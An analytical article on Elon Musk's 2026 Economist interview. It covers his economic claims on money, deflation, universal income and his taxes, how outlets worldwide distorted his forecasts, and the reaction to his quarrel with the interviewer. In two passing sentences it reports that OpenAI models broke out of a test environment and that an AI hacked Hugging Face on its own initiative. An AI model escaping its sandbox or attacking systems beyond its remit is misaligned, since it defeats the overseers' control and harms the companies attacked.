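Donald Trump revived the question in September 2026, when he promised Americans $5,000 each. Irwin (2026), in *The macroeconomics of $5K checks*, warned that borrowing about a trillion more dollars to pay households could overheat the economy. Economists gave a similar warning in CBS News' *Trump's $5,000 dividend would reignite inflation and swell the U.S. deficit* (2026). A trillion dollars is only about 3% of America's annual output, whereas Musk was proposing payments large enough to replace a salary.

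He has not said how large, and the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* notes that even sympathetic readers have struggled to find a dollar figure or a funding plan in what he has written. His rule does imply a limit, because the government can add money only as fast as output grows to keep prices steady. The following estimate, which is not Musk's, starts from a money supply of about $22 trillion, keeps V constant and assumes the government creates all the new money, although in reality banks create much of it when they lend.

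If output grew 27% a year, which would make it eleven times as large in ten years, the government could create about $6 trillion in new money in the first year. That would pay each American adult roughly $22,000, which is not a high income. By the tenth year it could pay about $190,000. At 2% growth, which is closer to normal, the first year's check would be about $1,600. Newly created money could therefore pay for a universal high income at the end of Musk's boom, but the government would have to tax or borrow during the bumpy years before it.

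Economists who responded to his April post disagreed about how serious this problem was. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He did not believe robots would produce enough to prevent inflation, and he expected AI to create new jobs in the medium term. The US government can create its own currency, so it would not have to go bankrupt, but it could still destroy the currency's value.

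Karl Widerquist, who has argued for a universal basic income for decades, was much more sympathetic. A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist regards Musk's version as the same policy with a new name. He supports a generous one and says economic growth is making it more affordable. He and Jack Rossbach calculate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in America would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. But he calls Musk's claim about inflation "wishful thinking". Musk might be right about prices, but no government could rely on that year after year, so it would eventually have to tax richer people to restrain their spending.

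### Deflation and central banks

Musk told Kamath he expected prices to fall because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Minton Beddoes that the government doesn't even have to print money because it can "change the database". If creating money is that easy, a government can create enough to stop prices falling.

The Federal Reserve would also want to prevent deflation, because it aims for inflation of 2% a year. If output grew by 27% a year, it could meet that target by letting the money supply grow by about 30%. Ben Bernanke, who later ran the Federal Reserve, argued in 2002 that a determined government can always produce inflation under a paper-money system. Musk's checks are one of the most direct ways to do this, and if the Treasury sent out enough of them, they would prevent the deflation that was supposed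 to make them safe.

But central banks don't always prevent deflation. Japanese prices fell slowly for much of the time between the late 1990s and 2012, even though the Bank of Japan kept interest rates close to zero. Much of the money it created stayed in banks, unspent. A central bank with no experience of 27% growth might well misjudge how much money to create, so a period of deflation is possible.

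Whether falling prices would be "the issue", as Musk put it, depends on why they fell. The Miami Herald article describes the usual dangers: people put off buying things, wages stall, and borrowers repay their loans in dollars that are worth more than the ones they borrowed. Those dangers are greatest when prices fall because people are spending less. American prices fell for most of the last quarter of the nineteenth century while output grew rapidly. The country as a whole became richer, but farmers in debt were furious.

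Musk also expected AI to help with the $38.5 trillion that the American government owed in February 2026. That month he said the country was "1,000%" certain to go bankrupt without AI and robots, according to Fortune, which pointed out that deflation would make the debt heavier in real terms. The debt can grow in real terms and still shrink relative to GDP. In Musk's illustration, each dollar of debt buys 10% more goods, but total spending grows tenfold, so the existing debt falls from about 120% of annual GDP to about 12%. That ratio falls because the government creates more money. If it created none, prices would fall by 91%, and total spending and the debt as a share of GDP would stay the same.

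Financial commentators have given Musk some support on the direction of prices. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high'* (Pringle, 2025) cites Rick Rieder of BlackRock, who wrote that AI may push costs down and output up. It also cites Ron Insana, an adviser to the fund manager Schroders, who wrote in 2023 that technological advances make particular goods and services cheaper. But Rieder called the result "disinflationary", meaning that prices rise more slowly, and Pringle found this to be the general view, whereas Musk predicted that prices would fall. In November 2025 he told Kamath that output would probably be growing faster than the money supply within about three years, or by around late 2028, and he agreed that deflation would then follow.

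### What people would still need money for

To defend the claim that money will not matter, Musk told Minton Beddoes that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and asked "what do you need money for" if machines provide more than anyone could consume.

Few people in rich countries now think about the price of salt or an email, and cheap robots could make the same true of many more things. Housing is an exception, because land stays scarce however cheap building becomes. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* makes this point about land in Tokyo and Manhattan, and argues that Musk's ratio of money to output hides this scarcity. The average price level can fall while the prices of scarce things rise sharply.

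Status is scarce too, because not everybody can have more of it than their neighbours. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* lists exclusive schools, desirable neighbourhoods and political influence among the things that robots cannot make plentiful. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete* adds live events and one-to-one advice, where people pay for someone's presence, and suggests that an abundance of good copies could make an original painting more valuable. Many of these would be luxuries in a world where everyone was comfortable, but people already work very hard for luxuries. The bitcoin investor Michael Saylor, who also disagrees with Musk about money, told Fore (2026) that technology had already made luxuries once reserved for kings commonplace, and the people who now enjoy them still use money.

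Energy and computing power raise a harder problem for Musk, because he wants to use so much of both. Even a quasi-infinite economy would have a finite number of gigawatts on any given day, and somebody or something would have to decide how many went to a base on Mars and how many to other uses. Prices do this now by making each user weigh what they want against what others will pay. The Mises Institute article argues that more complex production needs money more, since businesses can't compare costs without it. A superintelligent planner might manage without prices, but people would then depend on its judgement of what they should have, much like the citizens of Banks's Culture, who have no money either.

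Allison Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg, calls herself an AI optimist but disagrees with Musk's advice not to bother saving for retirement. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) lists "suspending the basic laws of economics" among the things AI cannot do.

Minton Beddoes also noticed that Musk's answer did not deal with the present, and Musk conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." This helps with an obvious contradiction in his position, that checks would be worthless if money didn't matter. The Mises Institute article also resolves it by treating the checks as a measure for the transition. But output will not yet have caught up during the transition, so Musk's argument that the checks won't cause inflation is weakest in the only years when anyone would need them.

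### Tax and ownership

Plentiful goods don't reach everyone automatically. The world already grows enough food for everybody, but about 670 million people went hungry in 2024. If a few companies owned the robots, they would decide what the robots made and on what terms, unless governments stepped in. *El trillonario y la periodista* (Molano, 2026), a column about the interview in Mexico's El Financiero, puts Musk's fortune at about 55% of Mexico's GDP and warns that AI could concentrate power and deepen inequality.

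Minton Beddoes therefore asked Musk whether people like him should pay more tax to support those who lost their jobs. He said he already paid a lot and had set a record for the most tax "ever paid by a human". She suggested this was because he was the world's richest man. "Well, even before that," he said. He expected to pay "many trillions" in the end and was fine with it, though he thought tax would also become somewhat irrelevant.

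The record tax bill is plausible. Hetzner (2021), in *Elon Musk fires back at critics*, reports that Musk expected to pay more than $11 billion for 2021, which may have been the largest tax bill in history. But he was already the richest person in the world that year, so "even before that" was wrong if this was the bill he meant. The amount was about 4% of his $251 billion fortune. In 2018 he paid no federal income tax, according to a ProPublica investigation cited in Fortune (2021).

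Musk then said he paid 40% federal tax on his stock options and about 5% to California, where he spends some 30% of his time, and that another 45% would go in tax when he died, leaving a quarter. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Taxes Could Wipe Out Three-Quarters of His Wealth* quotes the same figures. The income tax rates are about right, but the top federal estate tax rate is 40%, not 45%. Even at the rates Musk gave, 55% would remain after income tax and 55% of that, or about 30% of the original amount, after estate tax. With the correct estate tax rate, 33% would remain.

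A larger problem is that he applied the tax on options to his whole fortune. He owes nothing on gains on shares he already owns until he sells them. *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'* (Fox and Liscow) explains that if he never sells, his heirs can treat the price at his death as their starting point, which wipes out the taxable gain. Estate tax would still apply to those shares, but very rich families usually pay far less than the official rate. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns and found that those who died had paid estate tax of 0.8% of their wealth if they were married and 7% if they were single.

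Balkir and colleagues also found that all taxes together took 24% of the economic income of the top 400 in 2018–2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for the highest salary earners. Economists dispute these figures. David Splinter adjusted them for several things, including family fortunes spread over more than one tax return, and concluded that the top 400's rate was 13 percentage points above the overall rate, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). Two estimates of Musk's own rate are far below the three-quarters he described. Reason's *No, Elon Musk Didn't Pay a 3.27 Percent Tax Rate* quotes the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, who put it at 27% of his income for 2013–2018, or about 3% if income includes gains on shares he had not sold.

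His figure of "many trillions" also depends on his becoming much richer, a forecast that makes sense only if dollars still have value. To pay $3 trillion at the rates he gave, he would need a fortune of about $4.3 trillion, nearly four times what he was worth on the day SpaceX floated.

Minton Beddoes then asked about giving ordinary people shares in companies like his. She mentioned Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and the Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. Musk said he had floated SpaceX partly so that the public could own some of it. But people have to buy those shares, which is little help to someone who has just lost a salary. When she asked again about distributing them, he said "Right" and moved on to his tax rates.

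Shares alone would not have given Americans much money in July 2026. Dividing SpaceX, then worth $1.6 trillion, equally among them would have given each about $4,700, a little less than Trump's promised check. They could have collected it only once, by selling their shares. A share in the machines would provide a real income only if the machines' value grew as Musk expects, but in that case early shareholders would gain without needing to ask for a new payment every year. Altman has moved towards this idea. Rogelberg reports that he once supported a basic income and now prefers "collective ownership".

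### Khosla's condition

Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor with large stakes in AI, accepted most of Musk's prediction but added a condition. He wrote on X that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this with an essay Khosla wrote in 2024. In it he argued that AI could make a comfortable life possible for everyone because it replaces human brainpower, whereas earlier inventions extended it. He also warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and that falling prices and wages could widen the gap. He said the outcome would depend on whether elected officials were willing to redistribute.

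Khosla's account of the problem is better than Musk's because it treats making things and distributing them as separate tasks. But it also undermines the prediction that he meant to amend, that money will not matter. His remedy is a universal basic income, and even in his version of a good 2036, money would matter a great deal to the people who lived on that income.

Marinescu, the University of Pennsylvania economist, has studied basic income as a way to help people who lose work to AI, particularly young people who haven't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. Rogelberg reports that she worries the people who gain from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. "But right now," she said, "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses." That is a reason to settle the taxes or the shares early, while people who may end up winning still have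 some interest in insuring themselves against losing.

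## How the press reported the interview, and what it got wrong

Musk's forecasts reached most of the world as headlines, many of them translated. The Economist released the full video and the ten-minute clip on 23 July. The clip leaves out the discussions of jobs, money and China, so it mattered which version a reporter watched.

### Where the story went

Quiroz-Gutierrez published Fortune's report at 3:19 that afternoon, New York time, and led with competitor testing, which hardly any other outlet did. iProfesional's *Elon Musk predijo cuándo los humanos perderán el control total* (2026), from Argentina, followed an hour and a half later and led with the prediction of when humans will lose control. That night RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, published *Musk predice cuándo la inteligencia artificial dejará atrás al ser humano* (2026), about AI leaving humans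 behind. In Australia, The Nightly reprinted The Economist's article.

On Friday 24 July, Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence became the main story. In Britain, Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, told small firms that they had more and more to lose by ignoring AI. Tiempo de San Juan's *Para Elon Musk, la inteligencia artificial superará a la humana* (2026), from Argentina, led with the same forecast, as did Zazoom's *Elon Musk all'Economist* (2026), on an Italian news aggregator. Both videos reach that forecast within about a minute, which probably helps explain its prominence. Semana's *Los humanos probablemente ya no estarán a cargo* (2026), from Colombia, focused instead on the prediction that humans will probably no longer be in charge. The British trade site Advanced Television led with the claim that nobody can stop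 AI, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn led with the risk of extinction.

Other outlets led with money and work. India's Free Press Journal put "Money Won't Matter In 2036" in its headline. In Buenos Aires, El Economista collected 100 quotations under the headline *Elon Musk anticipó el fin del dinero y del trabajo* ("Elon Musk predicted the end of money and work"). *Inside Elon Musk's Mind*, in the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today, opens with a future of robots and much higher productivity.

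China's prospects in AI made headlines mainly in China, and not at once. Wallstreetcn's report on 24 July left the subject out. Its transcript follows the clip almost question by question, so its reporter had probably seen only the clip. On 26 July Sina carried a text saying that China would lead in the end, which cnyes also ran. A day later TOP创新区研究院's *马斯克对《经济学人》承认* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, put much the same idea in its headline. In English, AskFuzz's *Musk warns China may overtake US in AI race*, an aggregator article, called his remarks a "stark warning". But Musk had sounded rather impressed by Chinese models and robots, and he saw no point in banning American companies from using the models.

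Coverage continued for three more weeks. In Hungary, Csernyánszky's *Elon Musk: Az AI öt éven belül meghaladja az emberiség teljes intelligenciáját* (2026) led with the prediction about intelligence on 27 July. The next day Il Foglio's *Elon Musk’s version* (2026) recommended the interview to Italian readers for its account of digital and physical intelligence. On 29 July 席's *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (2026) explained to Huxiu's readers what the interview might mean for their wages and savings, and RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026) reported it for Thai investors. In Lithuania, 15min's *Elonas Muskas* came out around the middle of August. Alvy's *Las predicciones de Elon Musk, el moderno «Casandra», para el futuro cercano* (2026) appeared on the Spanish blog Microsiervos on 16 August. Its title compares Musk to Cassandra, as does the opening of The Economist's article.

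### What Musk said and what readers got

The left-hand column follows the transcript of The Economist's full video. Quotations from other languages are translations.

| What Musk said | What readers got | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" | Ingham's headline: AI "will surpass human intelligence within five years" | A guess becomes a certainty, and the benchmark drops from all people combined to something nearer one person |
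| The same | Advanced Television: "AI compute will exceed the sum of all human intelligence" | The forecast now compares an amount of processing with an ability |
| Abundance is likely, "assuming that there's not World War III" | Advanced Television: everyone will have what they want, "at least in economies that embrace AI" | His condition disappears and one he never set replaces it |
| Humans staying in control is "unlikely" | iProfesional: when humans "will lose total control" of AI | A claim about who runs the world becomes one about a technology |
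| The risk from AI and robots is "not zero" | TOP创新区研究院: Musk admits a 10–20% risk of extinction | He appears to endorse a figure he declined to repeat |
| Work will be "optional" | El Economista: "the end of money and work" | People who might choose to work disappear from the forecast |
| AI is a function of "whatever the limiting factor is" | TOP创新区研究院: AI capability = chips × electricity | Extra electricity seems to help China even while it lacks chips |
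| Chinese companies have "a good chance" of leading "at some point" | cnyes: China "will eventually lead" | A possibility becomes a certainty |
| Civil war in Britain is "probably 20 years away", if current trends continue | The Economist's article: "within 20 years" Britain "will be engulfed in civil war" | Both the doubt and the condition disappear, and his estimate becomes a deadline |

### Shortened claims

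Most of these changes shorten the claim to fit a headline, so it is fairer to check whether the article restores what was cut. Ingham's article quotes both "may" and "sum" in the first line under the headline. In RYT9's headline, Musk warns that AI will be smarter than humans in five years, but the Thai text below it keeps "may", the sum and the exception for a world war.

Dropping "may" makes Musk sound surer than he was, while dropping "sum" makes him look more cautious than he is. He separately predicts that AI will be smarter than any one person by the end of 2027. Someone who reads only that AI will surpass human intelligence in five years will probably think he means this milestone, and conclude that he expects it in 2031.

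Csernyánszky kept the total but told readers that it covered knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to human intelligence. Musk gave no such definition, and adding one hides the biggest weakness in the forecast, which is that nobody knows what he was adding up. Six days later the same newspaper, Népszava, published a more careful piece, *Kié lesz az MI által teremtett jövő?* (2026), which restored the word "may" and left the total undefined.

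The most important error was to narrow what Musk meant by control. He was talking about who would be in charge in 2036, which one disobedient program doesn't settle. iProfesional's headline implies that humans have total control of AI now and will lose it on some future date. By that standard, Musk's forecast had arguably come true before anyone published it, since OpenAI's models had already broken out of their test environment. 15min's headline similarly says that AI will become uncontrollable, though its summary goes back to "probably".

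Semana printed "Humans will probably no longer be in charge" as a quotation, but Musk never said that. His answer, "I think it is unlikely", is unclear without the question, so a headline writer had to paraphrase it. The paraphrase is fair and keeps his uncertainty, but Semana should not have put it in quotation marks.

One writer, 席, made Musk sound less certain than he was by reporting that money *may* no longer matter in 2036. Musk had said flatly that it won't. 席 also told readers that AI researchers disagree widely about such dates and are generally more cautious than Musk, which few of the quick news reports mentioned.

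### The risk figure and the date

One of two mistakes that go beyond shortening is the claim that Musk still puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%. Minton Beddoes put the figure to him in three questions, and he never adopted it. CEOInterviews.AI's summary of the clip *Elon Musk on AI* makes this mistake, despite a notice that it was "written from the verified transcript and checked against it". Wallstreetcn correctly reported in the body of its article that Musk did not deny the risk. But a subheading gives 10 to 20% as the probability, and the main headline compares AI to a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding, which is only the top of the range. Ingham correctly called the figure a previous warning.

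The other mistake is the date of the interview. TOP创新区研究院, Sina and cnyes say it took place at the Texas factory on 23 July, but it was recorded on 20 July and published on the 23rd. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face between those dates, so the wrong date makes it seem that Musk had already heard that an AI had hacked a company on its own initiative when he advised everybody to enjoy the ride. futurexlab correctly gave 23 July as the publication date.

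Quiroz-Gutierrez gave the correct day and explained why it mattered. He also made clear that Musk wanted government to act only if a company ignored a danger. His is the most accurate news story here, although one small detail is in doubt. He wrote that Musk answered "immediately" when Minton Beddoes asked how soon the testing should start, but in futurexlab's version she says the word and he agrees. futurexlab's speaker labels are unreliable, however. They also give her the line about setting aside differences for the good of the world, which Fortune and The Economist both attribute to him.

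### Lost and added in Chinese

Musk said Anthropic's staff seemed well-intentioned, then reversed a proverb by saying that the road to hell is "mostly paved with bad intentions". Wallstreetcn's transcript has the usual "good intentions" instead. That makes his compliment to Anthropic sound like a warning, and his next clause, about a few well-meaning exceptions, no longer makes sense. The transcript also wrongly attributes to Musk Minton Beddoes's remark that AI now seems inevitable, as Advanced Television did in its headline.

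Wallstreetcn reproduced Musk's slip about the gap between AI and chimpanzees, while TOP创新区研究院 corrected it without saying so.

That essay takes larger liberties. Its formula for AI multiplies chips by electricity, but Musk had described the smaller of the two as the limit:

AI = min(chips, electricity)

If AI capacity is chips multiplied by power, every new power station in China adds to its AI, but if the scarcer of the two sets the limit, new power stations add nothing until China gets more chips. This was Musk's whole point about the export ban, and the essay later identifies each side's bottleneck correctly.

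It also turned his deflation into "super-deflation", although prices would fall by only about 9% if output grew elevenfold and money tenfold.

Two exchanges in the essay did not happen as written. When Minton Beddoes complained that people in the Culture novels have no agency, Musk replied that they do. In the essay, he answers instead with a comparison between work and gardening, which he had actually made a few minutes earlier when talking about jobs. At the very end, she said she hoped benevolent AIs would prevent a civil war. In the essay he replies, "They probably will," but the full transcript contains no reply. Moving the gardening passage is bad editing, but the second reply looks invented, unless the transcription software missed a few words.

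### The Economist's own packaging

The Economist had the least excuse for getting this wrong, because its own staff made the recording, but it titled the clip as if it were a fact that humans will no longer be in control in ten years. In the description underneath, Musk only "thinks" so, and a chapter heading is phrased as a question, "Will humans be in control in ten years?" The title spread most widely, and that evening someone posted it on Free Republic, an American forum, above a summary that correctly described Musk as doubting that humans would stay in control.

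The written article is better, and it keeps both "may" and "sum". But it reports his prediction that money will become meaningless within ten years without mentioning that he had ruled out a world war. It also quotes him as saying "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass" but leaves out his next words, "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". That omission matters because the article is built around three dated predictions.

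Two passages in the article attribute ideas to Musk that were not his. Minton Beddoes suggested that there might need to be large-scale redistribution of wealth, but the article says Musk did. He answered her that the Treasury should send people cheques, and when she asked again whether he should pay more tax, he said he didn't agree. Musk also wanted AI companies to report risks to Washington and Beijing only if they were serious dangers that the model's maker had failed to address, but the article says he wanted them to report any risks they found.

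The article reports that Musk sometimes believes the universe is "a computer simulation created by aliens". He said his life was so preposterous that it made him believe in simulation theory, but he did not say who might be running the simulation. The mention of aliens is a harmless gloss for readers unfamiliar with the theory, and it matters mainly because it reappears in a text presented as a transcript.

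### The "transcript" with a Mars landing in it

That text is the one on cnyes, and the Sina article is the same work, posted by an account called 热点聚焦 at 11:42 on 26 July. Both sites credit 财经会议圈 (roughly "Finance Conference Circle"), so the two copies don't corroborate each other.

The Sina version, in the simplified characters used in mainland China, is probably closer to the original. Its chimpanzee passage uses 全局, "the overall situation". The cnyes version, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, has 全域, the word Taiwanese programmers use for a "global" variable. A human translator would be unlikely to choose 全域 there, but software that converts simplified text to traditional often makes that kind of substitution.

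Both sites publish what they call the original English transcript, but it runs to about a thousand words for an 85-minute conversation. It omits Musk's slip about the chimpanzees, which a genuine transcript would have kept. It also doesn't match the Chinese text above it. In the Chinese, Minton Beddoes says that Musk put billions of dollars into Trump's campaign, when the true figure was around $290 million. In the English she says he "invested heavily", and in the video she says he spent a lot of money.

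Whoever wrote it knew the interview. The English text omits the bananas but includes the jungle, the child named after an Indian physicist and the Gates Foundation. Much of the text condenses the interview fairly, though without the hedges. It even keeps the exception for nuclear war that The Economist's article left out. The Chinese introduction is much less accurate. It claims that Musk vowed never to press a stop button, when he had said only that he sometimes thought people probably shouldn't. It also claims that he called America's technology blockade futile, although he had told Minton Beddoes that the ban on chip exports was leaving China short of chips.

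The additions are a different matter, and most of them have a likely origin.

| In the cnyes and Sina text | In the full interview | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX aims to land people on Mars in 2028 | She asks whether he has lost interest in Mars, and he gives no date | His post of September 2024, which put the first crewed flights four years away if uncrewed landings went well |
| China's electricity output could reach three times America's by 2026 | His guess is four times, with no year | A similar estimate from the Moonshots podcast, released in January 2026 |
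| He should have focused more on his companies than on politics | He got "carried away" | His interview with Katie Miller in December 2025 |
| An alien civilisation may have built our universe as a simulation | Simulation theory, without aliens | The Economist's article |
| A peace deal must respect Russia's "legitimate security concerns", and sanctions alone won't work | Russia will need some concessions, and he does not mention sanctions | Unclear |

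The best clue to this text's origin is its mention of aliens, which appear in The Economist's article but not in the full transcript, so the writer had probably read the article. The rest reads as if a person or a language model filled gaps with things Musk had said on other occasions. Neither site explains how 财经会议圈 produced the text.

The 2028 date in the Mars exchange would mislead anyone tracking Musk's predictions. By March 2025 he had already moved the date, saying that people might land as soon as 2029 but that 2031 was more likely. According to a Wallstreetcn headline from 10 July 2026, he expected a Mars landing in five years, which also means 2031. If he had told Minton Beddoes 2028, he would have brought the landing forward by three years in under two weeks, and that change would itself have been news. futurexlab's Japanese version of the passage has no landing date either. The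 passage about Russia could do more harm, because it attributes to Musk a phrase that Moscow uses to justify its demands. In the interview he argued for concessions because people would otherwise keep dying for nothing, and he added that this did not make him pro-Russian.

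## How the public, commentators and Musk himself reacted

News reports mostly led with Musk's forecasts, but much of the argument in the following days was about the quarrel over Europe, immigration and the media. Both his critics and his admirers saw it as confirming their views.

### What they quarrelled about

According to the transcript of The Economist's full video, Minton Beddoes told Musk that he was backing far-right parties in Europe and giving his 240 million followers a false picture of a continent overrun by dangerous Muslim immigrants. She cited his claim that civil war in Britain was inevitable and his promotion of *Citizen Vigilante*, a film she said glorified the murder of an immigrant family. Musk said the people he supported were normal and wanted secure borders, safe cities and sensible spending. He expected civil war if current trends continued because, he said, a fast-growing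 group held beliefs opposed to Western ones. When she said some people loathed him for interfering in the politics of countries he didn't live in, he replied that people hated journalists far more. They agreed that Europe needs secure borders and that Britain should not jail people for social media posts.

When she and Musk discussed which continent was more dangerous, Minton Beddoes said she would get her fact-checkers to look into it. Neither the article nor the leader that The Economist published with the video contains crime figures. The London Economic, a British news site, wrote that statistics repeatedly show Musk's claims about London to be false. Minton Beddoes was right about murder, since America's rate is four or five times Britain's. But she exaggerated when she called London much safer than any American city, because some smaller American cities go a year without a murder.

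Musk was right when he said that more people die of heat in Europe than from guns in America, a comparison Gizmodo called a "meaningless gotcha". Researchers estimated that heat killed about 63,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2024. America had about 44,000 gun deaths that year, most of them suicides.

In the interview, Minton Beddoes also said that DOGE's sudden cuts to foreign aid had almost certainly killed people, and Musk insisted that the number was zero. An essay in The New Republic replies that researchers have documented hundreds of thousands of deaths. Totals of that size come from statistical models, which people can dispute. The essay also cites Nicholas Kristof of the New York Times, who described particular people in Africa who died after the cuts. His reporting is better evidence against Musk's claim, because a single such death is enough to disprove it.

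Musk's defence was that charities such as the Gates Foundation had tens of billions of dollars and could have stepped in. He assumed that because the money existed, it would reach the patients in time. He makes a similar assumption in his AI forecasts when he expects plentiful goods to reach everyone in 2036.

### Two versions of the same minutes

Gizmodo published its article on the day of the interview, with a headline saying that Musk "melts down" over perfectly normal questions. Two days later, Raw Story's *Elon Musk ridiculed for multi-day meltdown after contentious interview* (2026) quoted Gizmodo's phrase and described the interview as a series of contradictions he could not explain.

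Conservative sites reported a victory for Musk. Garcia (2026), in *'False and misleading and nonsense'* for The Blaze, wrote in capital letters that Musk crushed the editor over the term "far right". Berrien, in *Elon Musk Flips The Script On Leftist Editor-In-Chief* for The Daily Wire, described a "blistering face-off" in which Musk turned the charge of being loathed back on the media. "Leftist" is an odd word for Minton Beddoes, who had told Musk that her paper stood for limited government and individual freedom. Musk had said he agreed with that.

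Gizmodo and Berrien quoted different parts of the same exchange. Gizmodo quoted Musk saying he didn't care if some people loathed him, and Berrien quoted him asking the interviewer whether she realised that people despised the media.

IBTimes UK's *'You Are Loathed Far More Than I Am'* (2026) says that polling paints "a more tangled picture" than Musk's boast. In a July 2025 Gallup poll, 33% of Americans had a favourable opinion of him and 61% an unfavourable one. That September, 28% told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the media. Favourability and trust are different measures, but neither Musk nor the media scored well. Only 8% of Republicans trusted the media, compared with 51% of Democrats, which helps to explain the headlines.

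Musk cited his quarter of a billion followers on X as evidence of his popularity. Following him doesn't show that they like him, since people also follow politicians and celebrities they dislike.

### Musk's posts

Musk kept arguing on X. The London Economic's *Toys out the pram!* (2026) reports that he called Minton Beddoes a "woke NPC" the day after the interview, and shared posts praising his performance. An NPC, or non-player character, is a scripted video game figure. As an insult, the term means someone who cannot think for themselves.

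On the evening of Saturday 25 July, Musk wrote of his interviewer, "She is a traitor to the West, plain and simple." He was replying to a user who had criticised her, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Melts Down at Celebrity Chef After Car Crash Interview*. Within the hour, the journalist Mehdi Hasan answered that the interview had gone badly for Musk, "so now she's a 'traitor to the West'". José Andrés, a chef who founded the charity World Central Kitchen, thanked Musk for his rockets and cars but told him he sounded like a tyrant. Andrés also accused him of calling a great journalist an enemy of humanity, which overstated what Musk had written. Musk replied more than a day later with an obscenity.

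*Who is Elon Musk calling a 'traitor'?*, Kaur's report for CNN, found that Musk had applied the word to the Spanish prime minister, several American politicians and anyone who opposes "remigration", the mass removal of immigrants. It also found that he had repeatedly shared versions of the slogan "first the traitors, then the invaders", which extremists use to mean that they should attack people who support immigration before they attack immigrants. The New Republic goes further and treats his post about Minton Beddoes as equivalent to calling her a "race traitor". The post did not mention race, so this is an inference from his other statements, though the slogan gives it some support.

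By the end of the month Musk had moved on to the subject of migration. Il Foglio's *The incendiary Musk, unpunished* (2026) reports that he posted doctored pictures of migrants arriving in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, with the comment "It's an invasion".

### The Economist's verdict

Before Musk posted any of this, The Economist's editors had called his political views "plainly bigoted" in the leader that accompanied the video. But they thought his claims about AI deserved examination, because he had been right about electric cars, rockets and satellite communications when other engineers and entrepreneurs were wrong. The magazine's podcast page, *Elon Musk's vision for AI*, doesn't mention the political quarrel.

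The editors accepted that AI could soon do astonishing things but thought Musk's timescale was too short, especially for robots. They worried more about his attitude, which they called "a dangerous fatalism" and feared would persuade other people not to get involved. They found competitor testing "flimsy and self-serving", because it would leave a technology that might decide humanity's future to a few men like Musk. They also asked who would finance the robots if people no longer had a reason to save, and why authoritarian rulers armed with AI would give up power.

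The leader also compared the two halves of the interview, which most partisan coverage treated as unrelated. Musk says Europe's welfare payments attract migrants. But if robots supplied everyone with everything, few people would have a financial reason to move to a richer country. When Minton Beddoes put a similar point to him, he said only that he didn't think his views were inconsistent.

Musk's two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because he predicted civil war in Britain only if current trends continue. But his AI forecast implies that they won't. By his own dates, the war would break out about ten years after machines had taken charge and made everybody rich. If he believes his AI forecast, he has little reason to be so sure about civil war.

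The editors mistakenly wrote in their leader that Musk expected people to be powerless "after as little as five years". He had given five years for AI's intelligence and ten for the loss of human control. Augustin (2026) repeated the five-year figure the next day on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The Dutch novelist Arnon Grunberg quoted the same sentence in *Task*, a post on his website, and repeated the leader's point that fatalism serves Musk.

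### Columnists who took the forecasts seriously

Il Foglio argued on 28 July for separating Musk the politician from Musk the entrepreneur. The Italian newspaper discloses that it made the article with its own AI tool and a long prompt from its editor. It calls many of Musk's political views repugnant but warns against "automatic 'anti-Muskism'", the belief that his technological predictions must therefore be nonsense. It also argues that Europe treats AI as a matter of regulation when AI also needs power stations, transformers, copper and building permits.

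The article's main criticism is that Musk's theory of institutions is much weaker than his formidable theory of supply. He describes how machines could make everything, but not how democracies would decide who pays and who controls the machines. But the article is too generous about his dates, because it advises readers to focus on the direction of change he predicts rather than take 2036 literally.

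In Hungary, Károly Banai made a similar distinction in Népszava on 2 August. He wrote that disliking Musk was not enough reason to ignore him, and that his predictions deserved to be taken seriously but not uncritically. Like other critics of Musk's claim about money, Banai expected land, homes and energy to stay scarce. He thought money might survive and the social contract based on work might disappear instead. He doubted that capitalism could continue in its present form if most people no longer lived from their work and a few companies owned the robots.

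Banai also noted Musk's business interest in the forecast, but did not conclude from this that Musk was wrong. He complained that inevitability easily becomes an excuse, because people who treat AI's progress as a law of nature stop holding anyone responsible for building it, paying for it or failing to regulate it.

Csernyánszky, writing in the same newspaper six days earlier, thought that business jealousy lay behind some of Musk's claims, and that his rivalry with Altman was speeding up AI development because he wanted to be first. Rivalry may well explain how hard Musk pushes his own company, but it explains his forecasts poorly, since he was already warning about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. He also praised Anthropic, which competes with him just as directly.

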